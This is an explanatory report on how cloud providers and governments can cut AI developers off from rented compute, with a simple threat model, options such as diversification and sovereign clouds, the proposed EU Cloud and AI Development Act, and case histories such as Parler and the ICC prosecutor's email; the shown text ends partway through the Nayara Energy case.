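# Access guarantees and coercive denial of cloud compute to AI developers

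## What is compute, and who can cut a developer off from it?

Compute, or computing power, means the specialised chips and data centres that organisations use to train and run AI models. An AI developer is an organisation that trains or adapts such models. Most developers rent most of their compute over a network from cloud providers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which own and operate the machines. A provider can therefore stop a developer's work remotely, and a government with legal authority over the provider can order it to. Coercive denial is when either of them cuts off a developer's compute, or threatens to, in order to make the developer or its government do something. An access guarantee is a legal, institutional or technical arrangement that makes wrongful denial harder to impose, more damaging to whoever imposes it, or quicker to reverse.

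*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists compute, data and algorithms as the three technical inputs to AI, and argues that compute is by far the easiest to control. Data, code and trained models can be copied easily, but whoever runs the building where the chips are housed can deny a user access to them.

A developer denied compute can no longer train or run anything on the machines it rents. This differs from denying users a finished model, which still runs but is closed to certain people or countries. The distinction is less clear when a cloud provider also sells access to developers' models on machines the provider controls, as the big providers do with models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Dropping a model from this catalogue denies it to users and costs the developer revenue, but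 the developer can still use its own rented machines.

### Training, running and renting

Training a model on a very large body of data requires thousands of chips working in sync for as long as the run lasts. Running the finished model, called inference, means answering users' requests around the clock, often from many sites. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) rates training as hard to move and inference as moderately portable, since a developer can keep copies of a model in several places. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (Brookings, 2026) describes training as far less tied to location than inference. Both can be true because the developer's options narrow once training starts. Before a run begins, the developer can pick almost any country with enough power, since no user is waiting for an answer. Once it has started, few other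 sites could take it over.

A developer that loses its training cluster can resume only from the last saved copy of the model, and only if a comparable cluster is available elsewhere. If the saved copies are stored with the same provider, the developer may lose the model too. Customers notice a loss of inference compute sooner because the product stops responding, though a developer with copies of the model elsewhere can shift part of the load.

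The leading independent developers are exposed to both. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Anthropic probably had a million or more. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip that analysts use as a unit of compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, both companies owned at most a small part of the compute they used: OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Google's and Meta's AI divisions mostly use their parent companies' machines.

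Developers rent compute in large part because building data centres takes so much money and time. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), reports that the biggest American technology companies will spend some $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026. It estimates that a one-year delay costs an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. A developer that rents gets a site where someone else has already secured the permits, grid connection and chips. By May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to its competitor xAI, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

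### Where the switches are

Access can fail at six layers, and different people hold the switch at each. The speeds in this table are rough orders of magnitude.

| Layer | Who holds the switch | How fast it acts | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and contract | Provider, or its home state by order | Minutes, unless a notice period applies | Only by appeal, lawsuit or a move to another provider |
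| Control plane | Provider, or its home state by order | Seconds to minutes | Not from inside the service |
| Network | Provider, telecoms carriers, host state | Minutes to hours | Sometimes, if other routes reach the site |
| Electricity | Site operator, utility, host state | At once | Only if the site has its own generators |
| Chip supply | Chip makers and the states that regulate them | Months to years | Partly, by using installed chips for longer |
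| Physical site | Site operator, host state, an armed attacker | Minutes to days | Only by moving or rebuilding |

The home state is the state whose law governs the provider as a company, and the host state is the state where the data centre is located.

Much of a provider's power lies in the control plane, the software through which it grants, limits or ends a customer's use of its machines. When a developer logs in, starts a machine or opens a storage folder, this software checks the request against the account's permissions. An employee of the provider can change those permissions from another continent. The contract determines whether the provider may do this and how much notice it must give, but the change takes effect even if it breaches the contract.

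A developer that rents compute is easier to cut off than one that buys chips. Once an ordinary chip has been delivered, the buyer can use it until it breaks, even if the maker later objects, though chips that can be disabled remotely would change this. A cloud provider has to authenticate the customer, run and cool the machines, and replace failed parts throughout the rental, so it can end access by stopping the service. Nobody needs to enter a building or use force, and the host state need not agree or even know.

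The main remedy is to move to another provider, which is slow. *Digital Sovereignty as a Quality Attribute for Software Architectures* (2026) cites observers who think European customers seldom manage to move a service even between two American suppliers. Providers now sell "sovereign" packages that promise more domestic control. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a survey of products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, concludes that they do add control over infrastructure and data but often shift the customer's dependence rather than remove it. A buyer would do well to ask who can administer the machines and approve changes to them after the sale.

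Cutting off a site's network or electricity is a less targeted way to put pressure on one developer, and a power cut stops every tenant. Host governments vary in how directly they could cut the power. In the United Arab Emirates, as Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy note, officials can direct state-owned utilities to put AI sites first, and presumably the same authority would let them put a site last. On-site generators offer some protection, and Colossus in Tennessee uses roughly 460 megawatts of gas turbines. A developer that loses a powered site cannot build another soon, because new data centres wait one to three years for a grid connection in the United States as a whole and up to ten in the Netherlands.

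A refusal to sell chips takes effect more slowly still, because installed machines keep running. The effect grows as they age, and the Carnegie model assumes a useful life of four years. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes over 60% of the world's AI compute to Nvidia's chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip. Substitutes from outside this supply chain are scarce. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei, the Chinese manufacturer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

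The physical site is the only layer where denying compute requires force, or at least someone's physical presence. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Brookings reports structural damage, interrupted power and flooding from the fire-suppression systems, none of which a contract or software setting could have repaired.

### How concentrated AI compute is

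*AI Compute Sovereignty*, by researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities, separates three questions: how much AI compute is located in a country, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips.

Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters was located in the United States and 15% in China. All of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to hold less compute than a single campus that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. China had three of the top 60 sites in Epoch's count (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). That ranking is somewhat uncertain because Epoch AI estimates that its site database covered 46% of world AI compute as of 3 December 2026 (range 30% to 79%), and most of the sites in it are American.

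Ownership is about as lopsided. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Meta had no cloud division, so developers could rent from only four of the five.

The Oxford and Aalto team studied only public clouds, from nine providers with about 70% of the world market. It found 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large linked data centres. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of them had AI chips. Those 132 were in 33 countries, only 24 of which had chips suited to training. American companies ran 87 of the 132, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t*. Many countries with AI chips therefore have them in data centres run by foreign companies.

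### The review of 775 data centres

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to measure how often that happens. To find projects in 193 countries outside the United States, they put one standard question about "sovereign compute projects" to an AI search tool, then checked the underlying news articles, government announcements and industry reports by hand. By the third quarter of 2024 they had found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. They recorded who operated each project and used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity, which few projects disclose.

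| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic (other countries) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than one project in five, but these included the expensive ones. To estimate the worldwide share, Richardson and colleagues took an industry estimate that 54% of computing capacity is in the United States and added the American-operated share of the rest, which gives about 76% (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48). Using the share for AI projects, 0.56, instead gives about 80%. This is their estimate of how much of the world's compute the US government could claim some authority over, either because it is in the United States or because an American company operates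 it.

The world figure depends heavily on the projects whose operators are unknown. Among projects whose operators Richardson and colleagues could identify, American firms accounted for about 75% of the value. If the unidentified projects divided the same way, the world figure would rise to about 88%. That is probably too high, because Epoch estimates that 15% of cluster performance is in China, where American operators presumably run very little, so the ceiling is near 85%. The search question also steered the sample towards projects labelled "sovereign", and it is hard to tell whether that raises or lowers the result.

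The researchers also defined "operator" broadly. They counted a company if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services there, and their starting list included Equinix, which mainly rents space and power to tenants who bring their own machines. Such a landlord can lock tenants out or cut their power, but it usually has no control plane from which to close a developer's account. The 76% figure is therefore a fair first estimate of American legal reach, but a less reliable estimate of how much compute someone in the United States could switch off by software.

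### One site, several governments

Several states can claim jurisdiction over the same data centre. Under the territorial principle of international law, a state may regulate what happens on its soil, so the host state has a claim. Under the nationality principle, a state may regulate its own companies even when they act abroad, so the provider's home state has one too. The state whose residents' data is stored there may also assert a claim. Richardson and colleagues stress that having a claim does not by itself give a state control. Control depends on whether the government can enforce its order, whether the company cooperates and what the states have agreed between them.

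If Microsoft runs a data centre in Kenya, the Kenyan government can tax it, inspect it, cut its power or seal it. The United States can give orders to Microsoft, whose staff and software run the service. If the United States ordered Microsoft to drop a customer and Kenya ordered it to continue, the company would have to break one country's law. Seizing the building would not help Kenya much, because it would have the chips but not the provider's control plane, updates or spare parts. An American order to keep serving the customer would also fail if Kenya cut the power. Because either government can stop the service, a guarantee of access from only one of them is incomplete.

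To support the home state's claim, Richardson and colleagues point to American and Chinese laws that oblige companies to hand over data wherever they store it. A duty to hand over data does not include a duty to stop serving a customer, so a government that wants to cut a customer off needs some other legal power. The researchers expect that the United States would have to negotiate such claims with host states.

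### Four reasons for a refusal

A closed account looks much the same to the developer whatever the reason for the closure. The conditions for restoring access are the best clue to that reason.

Coercive denial ends when the developer or its government gives in to a demand, which distinguishes it from commercial refusal, rule enforcement and rationing. In a commercial refusal, the provider acts for its own business reasons: the customer has not paid, the credit risk is too high, or the provider would rather not supply a rival. It may relent if the customer pays or offers better terms. Enforcement of a safety or security rule responds to a harmful use, and access returns when that use stops, or never. For example, Amazon closed the accounts of NSO Group, an Israeli spyware vendor, in 2021 after a forensic investigation by Amnesty International (Baker Institute, 2025). Rationing happens because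 there are too few machines, and a customer who loses out can wait or pay more. Epoch reported in May 2026 that chip rental prices had risen about 30% that year. The shortage persisted into November, when Cawley (2026) reported that AI data centres were absorbing new capacity as soon as builders finished it.

The boundaries between these are not sharp. A provider that suspends an account until the customer removes malware is also using compute to make someone do something, but few people would call that coercion in the relevant sense. Two tests help separate the cases. The first is whether the demand concerns the use of the machines themselves, under a rule that already existed. The second is whether the provider treats other customers in the same position the same way. A demand that the developer change an unrelated policy, or that its government sign a trade agreement, fails the first test.

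Scarcity makes the second test harder to apply. A provider without enough compute for everyone can turn away a developer that a government dislikes, or one that competes with its own models, and truthfully blame the shortage. Only the provider's records of who else was waiting and whom it served first would show whether it had singled that developer out.

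## When does a threat to withhold compute work, and can the target escape it?

A threat to cut off a developer's compute works when the developer expects to lose more by refusing the demand than by meeting it. The loss from refusing depends heavily on how long the developer would take to find other machines. Most ways of escaping such threats either shorten that time or reduce how many of the developer's machines any one company or government can cut off.

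### Hubs and chokepoints

The best-known theory of this kind of pressure is from *Weaponised interdependence*, by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019). They observe that international business networks tend to concentrate. Newcomers join the service that most others already use and large operators have lower costs, so a few hubs eventually carry most of the traffic. Companies build these hubs to make money, but a government with legal authority over one can use it against other countries.

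A government that controls a network hub can use it against an opponent in two ways. In the chokepoint effect, the government shuts the opponent out of the hub. In the panopticon effect, it collects information from what passes through. Either can bring what Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, calls a bargaining advantage, which is also the aim of coercive denial.

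To close a chokepoint, a government needs authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can order the hub to cut someone off. Farrell and Newman illustrated this with two networks, SWIFT and the internet. SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels, carried payment messages for about 11,000 financial institutions by 2016. The United States and its European allies could have a country's banks expelled from it if they agreed. American companies handled a large share of the world's internet traffic, and US intelligence agencies collected huge amounts of data from it. But the US government had no legal means of making those companies cut other countries off.

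Cloud compute easily meets the first condition, since Richardson and colleagues estimate that the United States can claim some authority over about three-quarters of the world's supply. The second has changed since 2019. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes the US export-control directive of June 2026, which led Anthropic to withdraw two models, as the closing of a chokepoint. But the directive denied users finished models and was not aimed at Anthropic's compute.

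The theory fits cloud compute imperfectly. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, so leaving by itself would be pointless. A developer gains little from having other developers on the same cloud, and can leave by itself if it can find compute elsewhere. Farrell and Newman exclude markets such as oil, where buyers have enough suppliers that nobody controls a chokepoint. Compute is in between because several companies rent it out, but few have thousands of suitable chips free at any moment. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) ties chokepoint power to switching costs and the time needed to build new capacity, as well as to market share.

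The panopticon effect could make a chokepoint more damaging. A provider bills for machines by the hour, so it knows how much compute a developer is using and can probably tell, without reading the developer's data, when a long training run is under way. Anyone with that information could time a threat for the middle of a run.

### What the target stands to lose

A simple model shows what makes a threat strong. The developer gives in if

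q × s × L × T > C

where q is the chance that the threatener carries out the threat, s is the share of the developer's compute affected, L is the weekly loss if all its compute were gone, T is the number of weeks it needs to switch, and C is the cost of meeting the demand.

Suppose a developer believes there is a 30% chance that the provider will carry out its threat, and rents 40% of its compute from that provider. Losing all its compute would cost the developer $200 million a week, and it needs 12 weeks to switch providers. These numbers are illustrative. The expected loss is 0.3 × 0.4 × $200 million × 12, or $288 million, so the developer does better to accept any demand that costs less. If it could switch in two weeks, the expected loss would be $48 million. It would then do better to refuse a demand costing $100 million, which it would have accepted if switching took 12 weeks.

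T depends on when the developer has compute again, however it gets it. A court order that restored access in two weeks would help at least as much as a two-week move to another provider. A legal guarantee that took a year to enforce would barely affect the calculation, unless the prospect of paying damages made the provider less likely to withhold compute.

The formula simplifies a lot. Losses do not rise in proportion to s, because a training run that loses 40% of its chips may have to stop, while an inference service can slow down or turn some users away. They also do not rise in proportion to T, because customers who tolerate a week's outage may leave for good after a month. The formula also omits the cost of moving to another provider.

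It also assumes that giving in makes the developer safe. If the developer expects a 10% chance of being cut off even if it complies, compliance reduces its risk only from 30% to 10%, and the most it should be willing to pay falls to $192 million. A provider or government known for making further demands will therefore get less for each one.

### What a threat costs the threatener

A provider loses little at first if its threat succeeds, because it never has to cut off the developer's compute. If the developer refuses, the provider must either carry out the threat or back down and make its future threats less credible.

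A provider that carries out the threat gives up rent. Anthropic's deal with xAI for the Colossus sites is worth up to $15 billion a year, or about $290 million a week, which xAI would lose if it locked Anthropic out and left the machines idle. It would probably not leave them idle for long, since xAI trains its own models and other developers are short of compute. A shortage therefore strengthens the threat both by making it slower for the developer to find new machines and by making it easier for the provider to replace the developer.

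Damage to the provider's reputation is harder to estimate and may well cost more. Every other customer would learn that the provider uses access as leverage, and the larger ones would start moving work elsewhere or demanding better contracts. A provider with few competitors has less to fear.

When a government orders a provider to cut off a developer, the provider loses the rent and the government loses very little. A government's threat is therefore usually more credible than a provider's, other things being equal. Woodward and Rogoyski note that American AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them a strong incentive to keep serving foreign customers. The June 2026 directive showed that a regulator can override that incentive.

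Governments that deny access lose leverage later, when other countries look for alternatives. Germany worked on wireless technology before the First World War partly to avoid relying on undersea telegraph cables that Britain controlled. More recently, as Farrell and Newman recount, an American decision to exclude the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from global supply chains led Beijing to reconsider its dependence on foreign chips. They expect the loss of allies to damage American power most, because allies control some hubs themselves and could credibly build others.

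### Why Europe built Galileo

The satellite navigation system GPS is an example of allies leaving a service that could be denied to them. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, while Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars.

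Europe did this although the United States was its ally and had attached no demand to the GPS signal. In the model's terms, q was presumably very small, but s was close to one for anyone who relied on GPS alone, and T was the time needed to design, build and launch a set of satellites. Even a small chance of losing the signal for years can justify a large expense. Europe also wanted the industry that a space programme would bring, so fear of denial was only part of the motive.

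Woodward and Rogoyski think American assurances are even less credible for AI than for GPS, because AI belongs to private companies that answer to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government. That argument seems weak for compute. Shareholders and creditors generally want the company to keep collecting rent, and a government, not a company, made the Europeans nervous about GPS.

A more important difference is that a "Galileo for compute" would need to be much larger relative to its users than Galileo is, and Europe would have to keep rebuilding it. Any number of people can use a navigation signal at once, and a phone can use several satellite systems together, so Galileo protects every user with a suitable receiver. But a chip that one developer is using is not available to another. Chips also go out of date within a few years, and Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that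 the hardware and energy cost of training a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

### Spreading compute across providers

The table applies the model to some of the ways out. All the figures are illustrative, and L stays at $200 million a week.

| Situation | q | s | T (weeks) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One provider with 40% of the compute makes a threat | 0.3 | 0.4 | 12 | $288 million |
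| The developer has split that 40% between two providers, and one makes a threat | 0.3 | 0.2 | 12 | $144 million |
| The home state threatens to order all the developer's providers to stop | 0.3 | 1 | 12 | $720 million |
| One provider makes a threat, but the developer has replacement machines on call | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2 | $48 million |
| The developer has moved the 40% to a domestic site that an enemy might bomb | 0.05 | 0.4 | 26 | $104 million |

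Using several providers lowers s, and it also lowers T if the developer keeps its software ready to run on any of them. But the developer then has to duplicate engineering work, accept smaller volume discounts and leave some machines idle. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a study of Hungary's battery industry, states the general rule that diversification is the structural defence against a chokepoint but reduces efficiency.

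This protects a developer against a provider much better than against a government. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and xAI, but all three are American, so a US government order to all of them would put s near one.

Businesses that use finished models can switch suppliers more easily than developers training their own. After the June withdrawal, Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reported that Siemens, Renault and Orange were each using American, European and Chinese models side by side. A business that has prepared can switch to another model over the internet the same day, but a developer in the middle of a training run cannot count on a second provider having enough free chips.

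### Local data centres and the strikes in the Gulf

A developer or government can also own the machines. If local staff run a locally owned data centre, no foreign provider can switch it off remotely, so q falls sharply for that kind of threat. Foreign chip makers can still refuse to sell replacement chips.

The cost of replacing withheld compute depends on the scale needed. By Woodward and Rogoyski's figures, a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, and European industrial electricity costs roughly twice as much as American. They consider frontier training out of reach for states that start with little AI capability. Running existing models for government and essential services costs much less, tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. That would keep important services going after a foreign cut-off, but it would not let a developer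 finish training a large new model.

Owning a data centre at home also exposes the developer to local disruption. In March 2026, Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. According to Computer Weekly's *Why sovereign cloud is a marketing fix, not an architectural one*, Amazon expected full repairs to take up to several months. Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank kept operating under weekly permissions from their regulator to use data centres abroad.

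These strikes cut off cloud customers' compute, not users' access to a finished model. The victims that Computer Weekly names are banks, not AI developers, and it mentions no demand they could have met to restore service, so this was not coercive denial in the usual sense. But a state that can destroy a data centre can also threaten to destroy one. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) lists Iran's drone attacks on data centres among the ways one country can hold back another's AI, along with cyberattacks and economic coercion.

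The Gulf customers were exposed both because the sites were within range of Iranian drones and because an American company ran them. Local ownership would have removed only the dependence on an American company. Hosting everything at home might have made the damage worse, since the banks needed foreign data centres to keep operating. A developer worried about both risks needs a second site far away. That site would probably be in another country, whose government could also cut off access.

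### Sovereign cloud products

A cheaper compromise is a "sovereign cloud" product from a large foreign provider. Thales, a French defence and technology company, agreed with Google in May 2026 to offer one in Germany, and Microsoft and IBM sell their own versions. These products can lower q only if the foreign company cannot stop the service. In some arrangements, local staff operate the control plane and can keep it running without contact with the parent company. An order from abroad would then stop updates and support, and the service would degrade over months instead of shutting down in minutes. If the parent keeps the control plane, it can still stop the service, so the customer gets very little protection for the extra price.

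Dominic Williams, who wrote the Computer Weekly article, thinks most of these products fail that test. Williams describes Switzerland's federal sovereign cloud as essentially rebranded Microsoft Azure and says the Swiss military refuses to use it. Williams founded the organisation behind a competing technology, and so has an interest in criticising these products.

That technology spreads software over machines from several providers and countries. A change takes effect only when enough machines agree to it. A customer can add Google machines and then drop the Amazon ones without interrupting the service, which would lower both s and T. But the machines check one another's work by repeating it, which would be extremely expensive for AI, and a large training run works best with all its chips close together. The design looks better suited to storing records or managing permissions than to training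 models.

### Pooled regional capacity

Countries that cannot afford large data centres alone can build them together and split the cost. A shared reserve lowers T because a developer that loses its provider can use the reserve instead. The EU already plans four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 AI chips each, as part of a €200 billion investment programme. Even five would have only about 500,000 chips in total, fewer than the roughly 550,000 that Woodward and Rogoyski attribute to Colossus 2.

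Like insurance, a pool is also vulnerable to everyone claiming at once. The reserve may be ample if one provider drops one developer, but if the United States ordered its providers to stop serving a whole region, every member would want the machines in the same week. Members would need to agree beforehand who gets machines first, and any machines they keep free for such an emergency would earn nothing until it happened.

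### The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act

The EU is considering a law that combines several of these approaches. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, responds to three non-EU companies' hold on over 70% of the European cloud market. EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. The proposal cites the risk that a decision in a country outside the EU could interrupt service. It aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years.

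Its best-known part is a scale of four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services. A European Commission annex sets out the criteria, and Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* summarises the top level.

| Level | Who can qualify | Protection against a foreign cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Providers established in the EU, with their equipment and customer data there | Little; the provider assesses itself |
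| 2 | Providers as at level 1 with staff in the EU, including those under foreign control | An outside audit must confirm measures to prevent foreign disruption, and the provider must block remote features in foreign software that could disable the service |
| 3 | Providers free of foreign control, unless the Commission has recognised the controlling country, with EU citizens as staff | As at level 2, with support only from EU residents and firms free of foreign control |
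| 4 | Providers with full transparency and control over their supply chain | No interference from a third country |

Level 2 raises the hardest legal question. A European subsidiary of an American provider could qualify if it showed that its parent's control does not oblige it to apply American sanctions or embargoes, except where European or national law accepts them. But the parent would still have to obey American law. A contractual promise would not change q much, but a technical separation that left European staff in charge of the machines might. The value of a level 2 certificate will depend on how closely auditors examine that separation.

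The criteria cover software but not hardware, so even a level 4 service could run entirely on Nvidia chips. Such a service would protect a European customer from a sudden cut-off, but not from a refusal to sell replacement chips.

Public bodies would have to buy at least level 1, and levels 2 to 4 for activities where a risk assessment finds that public order is at stake. They could avoid this if the cost were disproportionate. *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, by the law firm Eubelius, notes that the text gives no threshold, but that another recent EU proposal presumes a price difference above 25% is disproportionate.

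None of these levels would give a private AI developer a right to compute. Other parts of the proposal matter more to such a developer, including the extra data centres and a plan to allocate computing resources to "frontier AI priority projects" that the Commission recognises. The proposed EuroCloud Federation would let public bodies share idle cloud capacity, a modest form of pooling.

In early December 2026 the Act was still a proposal, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, had yet to agree on a text. On 11 November the two members of Parliament in charge of it presented a draft report, which is not yet Parliament's position (Matheson, *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act*, 2026). They warned of "sovereignty washing" and want common standards that accredited auditors apply uniformly. Their version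 would also require private companies in critical sectors such as energy and transport to assess whether their most essential activities need level 2 or above (techUK, *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*). Several EU organisations support the proposal, while others, mostly outside the EU, consider it discriminatory (European Parliament Research, *Cloud and AI development act*, 2026).

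### Is self-reliance worth the money?

One argument against self-reliance is that a developer may rarely need it. Suppose the developer in the first example could pay $5 million a week, or $260 million a year, for the right to take over other machines at two weeks' notice. Cutting T from 12 weeks to two would save it at most $240 million per threat, or $288 million if the reserve deterred the threat altogether. The developer would therefore need to expect about one serious threat a year to break even. If it expected one every ten years, the reserve would be worth less than $30 million a year.

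Spending on a national substitute can also fail to make a country independent. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI projects in which about 70% have a foreign partner, usually an American one. According to the index, building national data centres mostly moves a country's dependence to another part of the American supply chain. European companies also worry about falling behind. The German software company SAP argued in June 2026 that fully local infrastructure "may be neither feasible nor desirable" and that adopting AI quickly should come first.

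Supporters of self-reliance answer that today's prices are a poor guide. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, summarising their view for Raconteur, said that buying European hurts at first but gives local companies the customers they need to grow and become competitive. That is plausible for ordinary cloud services, but less so for frontier training, where the leaders spend more every year and Europe would still import the chips.

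The calculation for one developer also leaves out much of what a country would lose. If a foreign government made all its providers cut off service at once, hospitals and banks could lose service along with the AI companies. That government might also demand something a country should not trade away, such as a law or a vote at the United Nations. Those stakes justify a larger reserve than any single developer would buy, but not a copy of the whole American cloud. Most of the benefit comes from keeping essential services running for the weeks or months it takes to find replacements or settle the dispute, which requires far fewer machines than training a frontier model.

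## When have cloud providers cut customers off, and what did their contracts allow?

Cloud providers have cut off several prominent customers since 2021, in one case with about a day's notice. No customer in these five cases lost machines it was using to train an AI model, but the cases show how fast a provider can act and how much a contract or a court can help the customer.

| Customer | What the provider stopped | Reason given | Notice | Outcome | Type |
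|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parler, a social network (January 2021) | All Amazon hosting | Posts encouraging violence | About a day | A judge refused to order Amazon to resume service | Rule enforcement |
| Karim Khan, a prosecutor (by May 2025) | Microsoft email | US sanctions | Talks from February | Khan moved to a Swiss email provider | Compliance with a coercive government order |
| Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner (July 2025) | Microsoft email, Teams and other services | EU sanctions | Abrupt, according to Nayara | Microsoft resumed service before a court hearing | Compliance with sanctions |
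| An Israeli military unit (2025) | Some Microsoft storage and AI services | Mass surveillance of civilians | Not public | Other services to Israel continued | Rule enforcement |
| Meta (around March 2026) | Part of the access it wanted to Google's Gemini models | Too little capacity | Not public | Delays to some internal projects | Rationing |

Meta is the only AI developer among these customers, and Google limited Meta's use of a finished model, not of rented machines. The US government came closer to coercively denying a developer compute when it told suppliers to drop Anthropic.

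### Amazon and Parler

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, began hosting Parler in 2018. The social network was popular with supporters of President Trump and had about 15 million accounts. After Trump supporters attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, AWS decided that Parler could not control posts that encouraged violence. According to *Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2021), AWS emailed Parler on 9 January to announce a suspension at 11:59 p.m. the next day, and the site went offline that night. AWS said it had repeatedly raised the problem in the preceding weeks. Parler said it learned it was in breach only hours before the shutdown, though it acknowledged a backlog of 26,000 posts that might encourage violence.

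Parler sued the next morning. It relied on a clause that gave either side 30 days to fix a material breach before the other could terminate. Judge Barbara Rothstein pointed to the next clause, which let AWS terminate at once whenever it had the right to suspend. AWS could suspend for any breach, and Parler had not denied that the posts broke AWS's rules.

Parler also argued that the stated reason was a pretext, because AWS had not acted against Twitter over similar posts. But AWS did not yet host Twitter's main service, so it had nothing comparable to suspend. AWS objected to how Parler used AWS's own machines and relied on an existing rule, so the suspension looks like enforcement.

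To get service back while the case continued, Parler had to show that it would probably suffer harm that money could not repair. It said it faced extinction, but conceded that damages could compensate for much of the harm. On 21 January, ten days after the shutdown, the judge refused to order the service restored but let the underlying claims proceed. *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back* (Rosenblatt, 2021) reported that by then Parler had only a bare-bones website that relied on a Russian-owned service.

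### Microsoft and the International Criminal Court

In February 2025 President Trump sanctioned Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), after its judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. The order threatened fines and prison for any company that gave Khan "financial, material, or technological support", according to *Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025). ICC staff told Quell in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

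Microsoft has given different accounts of who decided to suspend the ICC official's email. It first told Danish media that it had been in touch with the ICC throughout the process that led to the official's "disconnection", and that it never suspended its services to the court itself. In June 2025, Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported Microsoft saying it had decided to suspend the account in consultation with the court. In February 2026 a Microsoft executive, Hugh Milward, told British members of Parliament that the decision was the ICC's, "not Microsoft's" (House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Microsoft later asked Parliament to correct that evidence and apologised for an "inaccuracy", according to Ground News' summary of The Register's reporting, *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*. The best-supported account is therefore the one from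 June 2025, in which Microsoft suspended one person's email after consulting the court and kept serving everyone else there.

The US government's action was coercive denial, because the sanctions punished the court for its investigations and had nothing to do with how Khan used Microsoft's email. Microsoft was complying under threat of prosecution.

Microsoft has since looked for a way to avoid repeating it. heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reports that Microsoft's lawyers concluded the company only supplies a technical platform, so customers must decide which of their employees may use it. That position might keep Microsoft out of a dispute over one employee, but it would be little help if the United States sanctioned the whole court, because the customer itself would then be the target.

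Eric Iverson, an American lawyer at the ICC, sued the US government rather than a supplier and won temporary protection from prosecution. But Quell notes that other Americans at the court would each have to bring their own case.

### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

Two months after the report about Khan, Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian company that runs a large oil refinery and is 49.13% owned by Russia's Rosneft. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the suspension to the EU's decision to sanction Nayara on 18 July 2025.

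Nayara went to the Delhi High Court under India's arbitration law, arguing that Microsoft had broken their contract, according to WorldECR (2025). The court issued notice to Microsoft on 28 July. Rediff (2025) reported that Microsoft restored email, Teams and the other services at 10 a.m. on 30 July, before the hearing. The court then closed the case but allowed Nayara to return if the problem recurred, and told Microsoft to address any further concerns.

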